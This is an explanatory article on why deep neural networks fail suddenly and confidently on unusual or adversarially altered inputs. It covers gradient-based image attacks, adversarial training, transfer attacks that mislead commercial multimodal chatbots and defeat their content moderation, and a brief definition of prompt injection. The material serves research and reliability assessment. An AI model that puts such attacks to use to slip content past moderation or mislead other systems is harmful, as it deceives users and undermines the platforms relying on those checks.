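# Brittleness of deep learning systems: sudden, confident failures on unusual inputs and what they mean for relying on AI for facts

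## What it means for a neural network to be brittle

Neural networks are computer programs built from many simple connected units. Numerical weights set how strongly the units affect one another, and the program learns these weights from examples instead of following hand-written rules. "Deep" learning uses networks with many layers, and most well-known AI systems rely on it, including image classifiers, Go programs, the vision software in driverless cars, and chatbots. Critics call such a system brittle when it does well on familiar inputs but fails abruptly and badly on unfamiliar ones, often without warning. Brittleness worries engineers who have to certify a product as safe, and it matters to anyone who relies on these systems for facts, including facts that a moral judgement will depend on, such as what a photograph shows or what an action will cause.

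### From an input to a confidence

A toy network shows how an answer and its confidence arise. It sorts animals into cats, dogs and rabbits from two measurements, ear length and snout length, in some convenient unit. For each class it multiplies the measurements by two weights and adds the results. Suppose that training has produced these weights:

- cat score = 1 × ears + 0 × snout
- dog score = −1 × ears + 2 × snout
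- rabbit score = 2 × ears − 1 × snout

An animal with ears of length 1 and a snout of length 2 gets scores of 1 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for rabbit. The softmax formula turns these scores into confidences. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides by the total:

confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

The three powers are 2.72, 20.09 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each power by that sum gives the network's confidence: 11.4% for cat, 84.4% for dog and 4.2% for rabbit. A real network has millions or billions of weights and many layers between the input and the final scores, but it usually ends with this same step. Language models use it too, with a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next.

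Training gradually adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over all the examples. The penalty for each example is usually the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. For the animal above, it is 0.17 if the correct label is dog and 3.17 if it is rabbit. Because the penalty is averaged, a kind of input that rarely appears among the examples has very little influence on the result.

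The confidences always add up to 100%, and there is no class for "none of these". A pike has no ears (0) and a long snout (3), so the toy network computes scores of 0, 6 and −3 and answers "dog" with 99.7% confidence, well above its confidence for the actual dog. Real networks also often remain highly confident on inputs very different from their training data.

### Familiar, unfamiliar and hostile inputs

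The training distribution is the range of inputs a network learned from, together with how often each kind occurred. Developers normally test a network on examples held back from training, but Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that they almost always draw those examples at random from the same collection as the training data. A good test score is therefore evidence of how well the network handles inputs from the training distribution.

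An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. It will probably handle colour pictures, but it cannot label a fish as a fish if there were no fish in its training data. These results are easy to guess, but people cannot always tell in advance which inputs will differ from the training data in ways that affect the network's performance.

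Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately chosen or altered to make a network get them wrong. A famous one is a photograph of a panda with changes too small for people to see. Lohn treats them as a special case of out-of-distribution inputs, distinguished by the attacker's intent and a narrow set of techniques. The term has since widened, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers test AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), also counts prompt injection as an adversarial example. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions for the agent to carry out an unauthorised task.

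Unfamiliar and hostile inputs need different measurements. Average-case performance is the share of answers a network gets right when inputs occur at their natural frequency. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the hardest input in a permitted set. The set needs a limit, since anyone can defeat an image classifier by painting over the whole image. The usual limit for altered images is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to each pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of images the network still gets right when each may be altered within that budget.

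Average-case accuracy and robust accuracy can be very far apart. Suppose a network labels 990 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but each of those 990 can be altered, within the budget, so that the network gets it wrong. Its average-case accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is zero. Average-case accuracy matters when images vary by chance, as they do with the weather, while robust accuracy matters when an attacker is searching for images the network will get wrong.

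A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 1,000 answers that a calibrated network gives with 90% confidence, about 900 are right. Calibration is an average over some distribution of inputs, so a network can be calibrated on familiar inputs and badly overconfident on others. Calibration is also not enough for a user who wants to know which answers to check. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. A network that is right on 80% of questions and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 20% of answers that are wrong.

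### How the word changed sides

Complaints about brittleness in AI are older than deep learning and were first made about a rival approach, expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a narrow field. These were the most admired AI programs of the early 1980s. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually failed to recognise their own limitations.

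McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before that. If a doctor typed in a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". This failure looks clumsier but is much safer, because the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere.

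Researchers proposed different cures for brittleness. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed it on problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. They argued that people cope with surprises by falling back on increasingly general knowledge, so they planned to spend a decade writing such knowledge down, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia (an object can't be in two places at once). John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary computing, looked to learning instead, and called a 1986 essay "Escaping Brittleness". *Induction*, a book he and colleagues published the same year, recommends programs that generate and test their own rules, because these can perform and learn without the "brittleness" of most expert systems. Bull and Kovacs quote this passage at the start of *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*.

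Connectionists, as advocates of neural networks called themselves, promised graceful degradation. One faulty instruction can ruin a conventional program's whole computation, but a network spreads its knowledge over many connections, so its performance should decline slowly as units fail. A network should also tolerate faulty inputs. Given a description of a person with one wrong detail, a network memory would still settle on the person who best fit the rest of the description. The textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002) still lists graceful degradation under the "allure" of the approach.

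The promise covered only damage to the network and errors in the input, and it excluded some of those errors. A wrong detail does mislead the network if it makes the description fit somebody else better. Random errors seldom do that, but an adversary deliberately looks for errors that will.

Deep learning at first seemed to fulfill the promise. Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* describes a system that could read road signs so sun-bleached that they were almost illegible. But the article says it quickly became clear that such systems were easy to mislead, and it traces this realization from work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. By the end of the decade, "brittle" was a common criticism of deep learning. Lohn lists several critics who used it, including Douglas Heaven, whose 2019 *Nature* article was titled "Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool", and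 writers in *Wired* and *Forbes*. Lenat was by then more than thirty years into his project, and the slides of his talk in *The Promise and Limitations of AI* (Lenat, 2019) have headings on the brittleness of both "right-brain" AI, which runs on statistics, and "left-brain" AI, which runs on logic.

### Severe, sudden, without warning

People have come to use "brittle" for three separate claims about a system: that its failures are severe, that they are sudden as the input changes, and that they come without warning. McCarthy's definition includes the lack of warning but not suddenness. Engineers put suddenness first. David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, describes brittleness in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* as "a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge system boundaries", and his examples include the loss of the space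 shuttle Columbia. A system can have one of these faults without the others, and no single measurement covers all three.

A simple way to measure the severity of brittleness is to divide accuracy under bad conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) does for agents whose tools or infrastructure fail. A network that drops from 95% to 38% scores 0.4. This score treats all mistakes alike, though confusing two breeds of dog matters less than missing a pedestrian. A better measure weights mistakes by the harm they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* estimates risk as the probability of a failure times its expected severity. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses and does 10,000 units of harm is therefore ten times as great a risk as one that occurs once in 1,000 uses and does 10 units. Most failures of AI agents are harmless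 but a few are catastrophic, so a test that only counts errors can miss nearly all of the risk.

Testing whether a system fails suddenly requires changing the input by degrees and plotting performance against the size of the change. If the system is brittle, the curve drops steeply at some point. In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh took this idea from materials science, where glass shatters and copper bends. They proposed measuring brittleness as performance within the specified tolerance divided by performance outside it, each taken as an area under the curve. This ratio does not fully capture their definition of brittleness as a sudden and steep decline. For example, two systems might both perform at 0.9 inside their limits. Just outside, one drops at once to 0.3 and stays there, while the other declines in a straight line to zero over two thirds of the range and stays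 at zero. Both areas outside are 0.3, so both systems get a brittleness of 3 even though only one failed suddenly, and the slope has to be measured separately to tell them apart.

Average accuracy can also hide sudden failures. Suppose that 1,000 photographs are gradually blurred and that the network's answer for each one flips from right to wrong at a different level of blur, with the levels spread evenly. Average accuracy then falls in a straight line, even though each individual answer changes abruptly. For someone who depends on the answer about one photograph, the useful measure is how the network's confidence changes as that photograph blurs. Confidence may fall gradually from 95% through 60% before the answer flips, or the network may switch directly from 95% confidence in one label to 95% confidence in another.

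A system gives warning of its failures if its confidence falls when its accuracy does. This can be tested by measuring calibration and discrimination on the unfamiliar inputs themselves. For discrimination, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares every task an agent completed with every task it failed and computes the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident on the completed task. A score of 1 means that confidence separates successes from failures perfectly, while guessing gives about one half. If two agents fail equally often but one scores high and the other scores near one half, only the first agent's confidence helps a user decide when to act on its output, when to check it and when to ask someone else.

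### Lohn's objection

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown, asked whether deep networks should be called brittle. He takes "brittle" to describe a component that works very well within some bounds and breaks easily beyond them, and he argued that deep networks don't clearly do either.

He found that networks fail far too often within their bounds, even when nothing unusual turns up. Safety standards for critical equipment set levels that correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. In aviation these run from one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The best image classifiers of 2020 chose the right label for somewhat under 90% of the pictures in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They missed more than one picture in a hundred even when any of a network's five best guesses counted as correct. A system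 that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach the lowest aviation level, and the lowest level for cars is a thousand times stricter.

Lohn argued that networks decline too gradually outside their bounds to be called brittle. He degraded 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening, brightening and blocked-out patches, at ten strengths each, and ran five standard networks on them without retraining. As Gaussian blur increased, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above chance. Many small blocked patches, like falling snow, lowered accuracy more than one large patch that hid the same share of the picture.

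For speech, he used published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text network. The figures are the share of words that the network and human listeners each got wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud (1992 set) | 3.10% | 5.03% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
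| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

Lohn concluded that the network loses more accuracy than people do in difficult conditions, but gradually and on a comparable scale. "Comparable" is a little generous, since the human error rate doubles between clean LibriSpeech and real background noise, while the network's quadruples. He also grants that the training data may have included similar accents and noise, in which case some of the results in the table are not for unfamiliar inputs.

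The objection applies mainly to the claim that failures are sudden, and there it has some merit. Ordinary degradation of an image or a recording often lowers a network's accuracy gradually, much as the connectionists had hoped. But some of Lohn's own curves drop suddenly, and all of them are averages over 1,000 pictures, so they could look smooth even if the network failed abruptly on every picture. Lohn also excludes deliberate attacks, arguing that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, yet nobody calls cars brittle for that. The comparison works for certification, where law and physical security help stop saboteurs. It works less well for a network that answers questions from the public, because anyone who can type can try to attack it.

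He says less about severity, because he counted wrong answers without weighing how serious each would be. He also did not measure whether the networks' confidence fell along with their accuracy, so his results neither support nor weaken the charge that they fail without warning. He does caution that a warning is not always useful. A driver-assistance system that detects an unfamiliar scene can hand control back to the driver, but a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger has to swerve or hold its course, however confident it is.

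## Images altered by amounts people cannot see

Lohn left deliberate attacks out of his assessment, but they produce the clearest examples of sudden, confident failure. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, for every image they tried, a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. Most researchers had assumed that a network that labels a photograph correctly would give the same label to any photograph that looks identical.

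Szegedy and colleagues started from a correctly labelled image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. Their best-known results come from AlexNet, the classifier whose success in 2012 drew computer vision towards deep learning. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet labelled each one an ostrich. The typical change to a pixel was 0.65% of the range from black to white, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

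Random changes do far less harm than deliberate ones. The same group altered pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection for testing simple classifiers. On a scale where the difference between black and white is 1, deliberate changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet accuracy was still 51%. Lohn's gently sloping curves for blur and noise are therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform on deliberately altered images.

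Keeping a network's weights secret is only a partial defence. The search needs access to those weights, but an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time. Images made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time, and random noise of a greater size fooled neither. Among simpler classifiers with no hidden layers, the rate reached 87.1%. Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on separate halves of the training digits. A "relatively large fraction" of the images altered to fool one network still fooled networks trained on the other half, so the errors can't just be accidents of one network or one set of examples. Agreement between two networks is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

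### Why many tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested GoogLeNet, another image classifier, on a photograph that it labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When they changed each pixel value by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, describes the earlier search as time-consuming and impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only a single step, which they derived from a theory of why networks fail in this way.

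The theory is easiest to see in a network with no hidden layers and two possible labels. Softmax then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

confidence in the first label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose that an attacker may change each input by at most ε and wants to make the gap as large as possible. The best choice is to raise an input by ε if its weight is positive and lower it by ε if its weight is negative. Either way, that input's term in the sum grows by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so over all n inputs:

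shift in the gap = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × (mean absolute weight)

The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, one for each of three colours at each pixel. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness level, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. That would raise a gap of −2.94 to 2.96, taking the network's confidence in the first label from 5% to 95%.

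The toy network that sorted animals by their ears and snouts is much harder to fool because it has only two inputs. For a dog with ears 1 unit long and a snout 2 units long, the dog label scored 3 and the rabbit label scored 0. To close that gap, an attacker would have to lengthen the ears and shorten the snout by half a unit each, which anyone would notice.

An ordinary photograph's score is also a sum of 150,528 terms, but the photograph isn't matched to the weights, so its positive and negative terms largely cancel. The score therefore doesn't dwarf the attacker's shift of 5.9, which comes from changes that all push in the same direction. Random noise largely cancels too. If every weight had an absolute value of 0.01 and each input moved up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's.

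The failure in this example looks sudden because the change that causes it is too small for people to see. The gap moves in proportion to ε, and at half the change the network's confidence would be about 50%, but the whole rise from 5% to 95% takes place within one brightness level.

Real networks have many layers and aren't linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for this kind of attack to work, because designers favour units that behave almost linearly, which are easier to train. Their attack uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient measures how much the penalty for a wrong answer would change if each input value rose slightly. The attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the penalty.

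This one step worked on a range of networks. On MNIST, it made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, another network was wrong 87.15% of the time, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers. The confidence scores therefore gave no usable warning of the errors. The MNIST changes were a quarter of the range from black to white, which is large enough to see, but people could still read the digits easily.

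Szegedy and colleagues' own measurements count against earlier explanations based on the complicated, non-linear shape of deep networks. Reducing accuracy on the training digits to zero took an average distortion of 0.062 for a linear classifier and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers, so depth made little difference. The linear account also offers a reason for transfer, since networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights. Another account, proposed later, is that the errors come from features that predict labels well but that people do not use. Attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, find errors that a single step misses, so a straight-line approximation is not always good enough.

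### Training against the attacker

The obvious remedy is to train the network on altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, generating new altered digits as the network learned. The error rate on digits altered by their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the new network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

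Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. They stated the goal as a minimum-maximum problem:

choose weights θ to minimise the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label and L is the penalty. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, who looks for the change within the budget that most increases L for this network on this image. The minimum outside represents the developer, who looks for weights that keep even that worst penalty low. Ordinary training also looks for weights that keep the penalty low, but without an attacker altering the images.

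In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program starts from a random point within the budget and takes several small steps that raise the penalty, pulling the image back whenever it leaves the budget. It then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on the resulting images. This takes far more computation than ordinary training because each weight adjustment requires a new attack.

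If the worst penalty for an image were low, no allowed change could fool the network on it. But the program only finds a bad change, which may not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final penalties were all very similar. They took this as evidence that other attacks based on gradients would do little better, though they granted that isolated worse cases might exist. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, and 64% when the altered images were made using other networks. They also found that robust networks had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones.

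When researchers measure a network's robust accuracy by attacking it, the result is an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it. Many published figures turned out to be much too high. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts how Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended networks in 2020 with a standard set of four attacks. They got a lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A common reason was gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient uninformative, so the usual attacks fail even though the misleading images still exist.

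Making a network more robust usually makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures, and the linear network suggests why. Suppose a pixel is typically brighter than some midpoint by an amount d in pictures of pandas and darker by d in pictures of gibbons. It adds d times its weight to the correct label's lead, and an attacker can subtract ε times its weight. If d is smaller than ε, the attacker can remove more than the pixel adds, so a robust network does best to ignore it. But thousands of such weak clues together can be very informative about unaltered pictures, so a network that ignores them makes more mistakes on those pictures. The handwritten digits in MNIST have few such clues because their pixels are nearly all black or white, which may be why adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments.

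Research papers seldom report the size of this drawback, so Bunzel (2026) calculated it in *VanillaBench* for the networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the same four attacks as Croce and Hein. Bunzel compared these networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design.

| | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust networks compared | 98 | 30 |
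| Most robust network: ordinary accuracy | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Most robust network: robust accuracy | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.44% | 46.69% |
| Average cost in ordinary accuracy | 7.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Best ordinary network of any design | 99.50% | 91.00% |

The best CIFAR-10 figure has risen a long way from 46% in 2017, but an attacker with full access to the most robust network in either column could still change the answer on about a fifth of the pictures it labels correctly. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that it is inherent in the problem, as well as attempts to reconcile the two kinds of accuracy. Two of the 184 networks in his matched comparison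 were slightly more accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

The figures also apply only to one kind of change, in which each pixel's value may change by up to ε. An attacker can also rotate the picture, recolour it or make large changes to a few pixels. Talluri describes a test in which Dai and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended models. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

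### Robust networks and human judgement

In some experiments, images designed to change the answers of adversarially trained networks also tended to influence people's answers. This supports the idea that a network that resists invisible changes sees more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) put this idea to a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

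Researchers took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and made 1,008 images, each designed to make two of them disagree. For each image, a search adjusted the settings of an image generator until one network favoured one label, such as "lion", and the other favoured a different one, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. The images often looked strange, but people largely agreed on the labels. The majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's own choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images designed to make them disagree with another network, the four networks predicted a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

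Part of this result follows from the design. When two networks give different answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them matches any person's answer, so the average over the four networks had to be 50%. Each network's own rate could still have differed from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues gave simulated viewers the category boundaries of one network, that network matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the other networks' rates fell. With real viewers, no network stood out in this way.

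The better evidence of a general mismatch comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not noticeably closer to people. These results don't contradict the networks' scores on RobustBench, because the generated images lie far outside the perturbation budget. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answers stable under small changes to real photographs, but gives no direct guidance about where the boundaries between categories should lie further away from those photographs.

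### Chatbots that accept images

Current multimodal models are also vulnerable, though they are much larger than these classifiers and answer in sentences instead of picking from a list of labels. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested ten commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each test they altered a photograph so that a model would describe it as if it were a second, unrelated photograph. They had no access to the models' weights, so they designed the alterations using openly available image networks and relied entirely on those alterations also working on the commercial models.

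The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. In one example, models described an altered picture of a butterfly as a person asleep in bed with cats. In another, an altered picture of an ostrich was described as a group of people riding an elephant.

Two free-form descriptions rarely match word for word, so the researchers judged success by similarity of meaning. They had the same model describe both the altered image and the real target. Another language model then rated the two descriptions' similarity from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0.5 counted as a success. Under the rating instructions, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 1 means nearly identical in meaning. The average rating across the ten models was 0.648, so a typical success captured the target's subject but not all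 of its details.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used a different attack with the same kind of rating, and reported how the success rate depends on the threshold. Their figures for nine commercial models and settings are:

| Rating needed for success | Lowest and highest success rates |
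|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 72.3% to 94.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 44.5% to 76.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 26.8% to 59.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 3.3% to 15.0% |

The success rates of 3% to 15% in the last row and 45% to 77% in the second are for the same altered images, but they use different definitions of success. At 0.9, an attack succeeds only if the model describes the altered picture almost exactly as it describes the target, so an answer with the right animals in the wrong setting counts as a failure.

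A high threshold is useful for measuring how precisely an attacker can control a model, but it can make the model look far more reliable than it is for a user who wants to know what a photograph shows. Suppose the attacker wants an altered photograph of a motorboat to be described as a flock in a field, and the model describes it as sheep in the back of a truck. The attacker has missed the target, but the user has still received a false description. Even the 0.5 threshold leaves out errors that don't resemble the target. It can also include answers that are partly true, since some descriptions mixed details of both photographs.

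A more direct measure is whether models still answer questions about the original picture correctly. When Nie and colleagues tested six models this way, average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered pictures to 16.1% on altered ones. This result doesn't depend on the choice of a similarity threshold.

These attacks succeed less often when the changes are smaller. The main results of both studies use a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet, and changes of that size can show up as a faint texture on smooth areas such as sky. At 8/255, Nie and colleagues' success rate on six models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. Yuan and colleagues measured success rates of 60% at 16/255, 28% at 8/255 and 4% at 4/255 on three models. An attacker without access to a model's weights therefore needs much larger changes than one who can compute the gradient.

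Nie and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently help. For GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high effort. Yuan and colleagues compared three models with and without extended reasoning and found that attack success rates rose or fell by less than three points. They suggest that the attack corrupts the model's reading of the image before reasoning begins. The model then reasons from false evidence, and more steps can make the false description more coherent.

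Some answers contained a warning. Gemini 3.1 described one altered picture as a surreal composite, and Seed 2.0, a ByteDance model, described another as distorted and glitched. Those descriptions would give a user reason to be suspicious, but many others were fluent and unremarkable.

Simple image processing can help more than reasoning does. When Yuan and colleagues slightly blurred the altered pictures, their attack succeeded 29% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4. In a similar test without blurring, the rates were 82%, 55% and 43%. JPEG compression made almost no difference. However, the attack was not designed to withstand blurring, and past defences that failed when retested suggest that an attacker who expected blurring could do better.

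The most serious errors came in a test of content moderation, in which models had to decide whether a picture contained violence, sexual content, shocking content or illegal activity. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before Nie and colleagues altered them and 9.1% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models also justified their verdicts with harmless descriptions, and one described a violent scene as people walking near a wall.

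## Ordinary objects in unusual poses and places

Image classifiers also fail on pictures that nobody has altered. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Strike (with) a Pose* by rotating familiar objects. They used detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects that belong to ImageNet classes and might appear in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a park bench. They rendered each object against a plain background and tested whether Inception-v3, a Google classifier that labels about 77% of ImageNet pictures correctly, could identify it.

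The network coped well with computer-drawn pictures of upright objects, correctly naming 83% of the views when the objects turned in steps of 30 degrees, as if on a turntable. When the researchers instead rotated the objects randomly about all three axes and placed them at random positions in front of the camera, the network got 3.09% of the pictures right for the median object.

Inception-v3 also misclassified real photographs of objects in unusual poses. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Alcorn and colleagues posed their 3D models to match photographs that the network had misclassified. When the photographed pose was unusual, the network misclassified 98.3% of the rendered copies too.

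The 3% figure is a poor guide to how often failures happen on the road, because random rotations show the underside of a bus as often as its front. Correct answers also clustered among objects close to the camera, so small size explains some of the errors. Even a person might not recognise the object from some angles, and the experiment did not test people for comparison. Alcorn and colleagues call assigning an arbitrary pose to one class "an ill-posed task".

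"Strike (with) a Pose" reports that AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got confidently wrong. This is little evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong anyway. The paper's retraining experiment is more informative. After AlexNet was trained on difficult poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. The network had learned what those particular objects look like from odd angles, and little of this carried over to another bus or bench.

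Inception-v3's median confidence was 41% when it was right and 21% when it was wrong, so a user who ignored low-confidence answers would have avoided many errors, but not all. It gave the 30 objects a total of 797 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence. Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that a slight turn is enough for a fire truck to be classified as a school bus with near certainty, though the typical error had much lower confidence.

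### Patterns that mean nothing to people

A network can also be almost certain about a picture that contains no object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such pictures by artificial evolution. Their program starts with random images, changes one of them at random and feeds the result to a network. If the network's confidence in any label is higher than the previous highest for that label, the program keeps the new image and may change it again later.

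One version of the program changed pixels individually and produced images that look like television static. Within 50 generations, an MNIST network classified these images as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the thousand ImageNet classes was only 22%, although it reached 99% for 45 of them. A second version built images from mathematical functions that create symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these patterns was 88%, about the same as its confidence in real photographs.

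Many of the patterns contain part of the real object. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When the researchers erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had raised it. AlexNet had apparently learned which details separate a baseball from the other 999 classes without learning what a whole baseball looks like. The toy network that classified a pike as a dog with 99.7% confidence failed for a related reason. An input can be unlike anything in the training data and still lie far from every boundary between classes.

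Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with an extra class for meaningless patterns. On MNIST this failed even after 15 rounds, because the evolutionary algorithm kept producing new patterns that the latest network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence in new patterns from 88% to 12%. The researchers suspect that such patterns are easier for a network to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

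A camera would hardly ever record one of these patterns by chance, but ordinary photographs can have a similar effect. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 photographs of things outside the thousand ImageNet classes, choosing ones that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, still labelled with high confidence. Another network's confidence was barely better than chance at separating these photographs from familiar ones.

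### Photographs from homes and from the web

People tend to photograph a chair upright, from a flattering angle, in a room where it belongs. A classifier trained on such pictures can do well in tests by relying on these patterns. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set designed to remove them. Nearly 6,000 people were paid to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each photograph, a phone app randomly chose one of four kinds of room, three viewpoints and 50 rotations, and displayed a box on the screen to show the person how to line up the object. After checking, the researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object.

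ObjectNet tested six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet also covers. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Classifiers improved on both tests over those years, but the gap stayed large. Training on some of the ObjectNet photographs helped only slightly.

That drop combines the effects of rotation, viewpoint and background, so it can't all be attributed to pose. ObjectNet also has its own biases. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset contains only common indoor objects that people can move. ObjectNet's photographs are easier than ImageNet's in one respect, because the object is usually in the centre with little in front of it.

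Hendrycks and colleagues instead looked for existing photographs that a classifier mislabels. Their collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and discarded every one that ResNet-50 labelled correctly or came close to labelling correctly, which left 8,925. They then limited how often any one mistake could appear and picked 80 clear photographs by hand. In the whole collection, they left out classes that are easy to confuse, so a typical error is a large one, such as calling a cat a candle.

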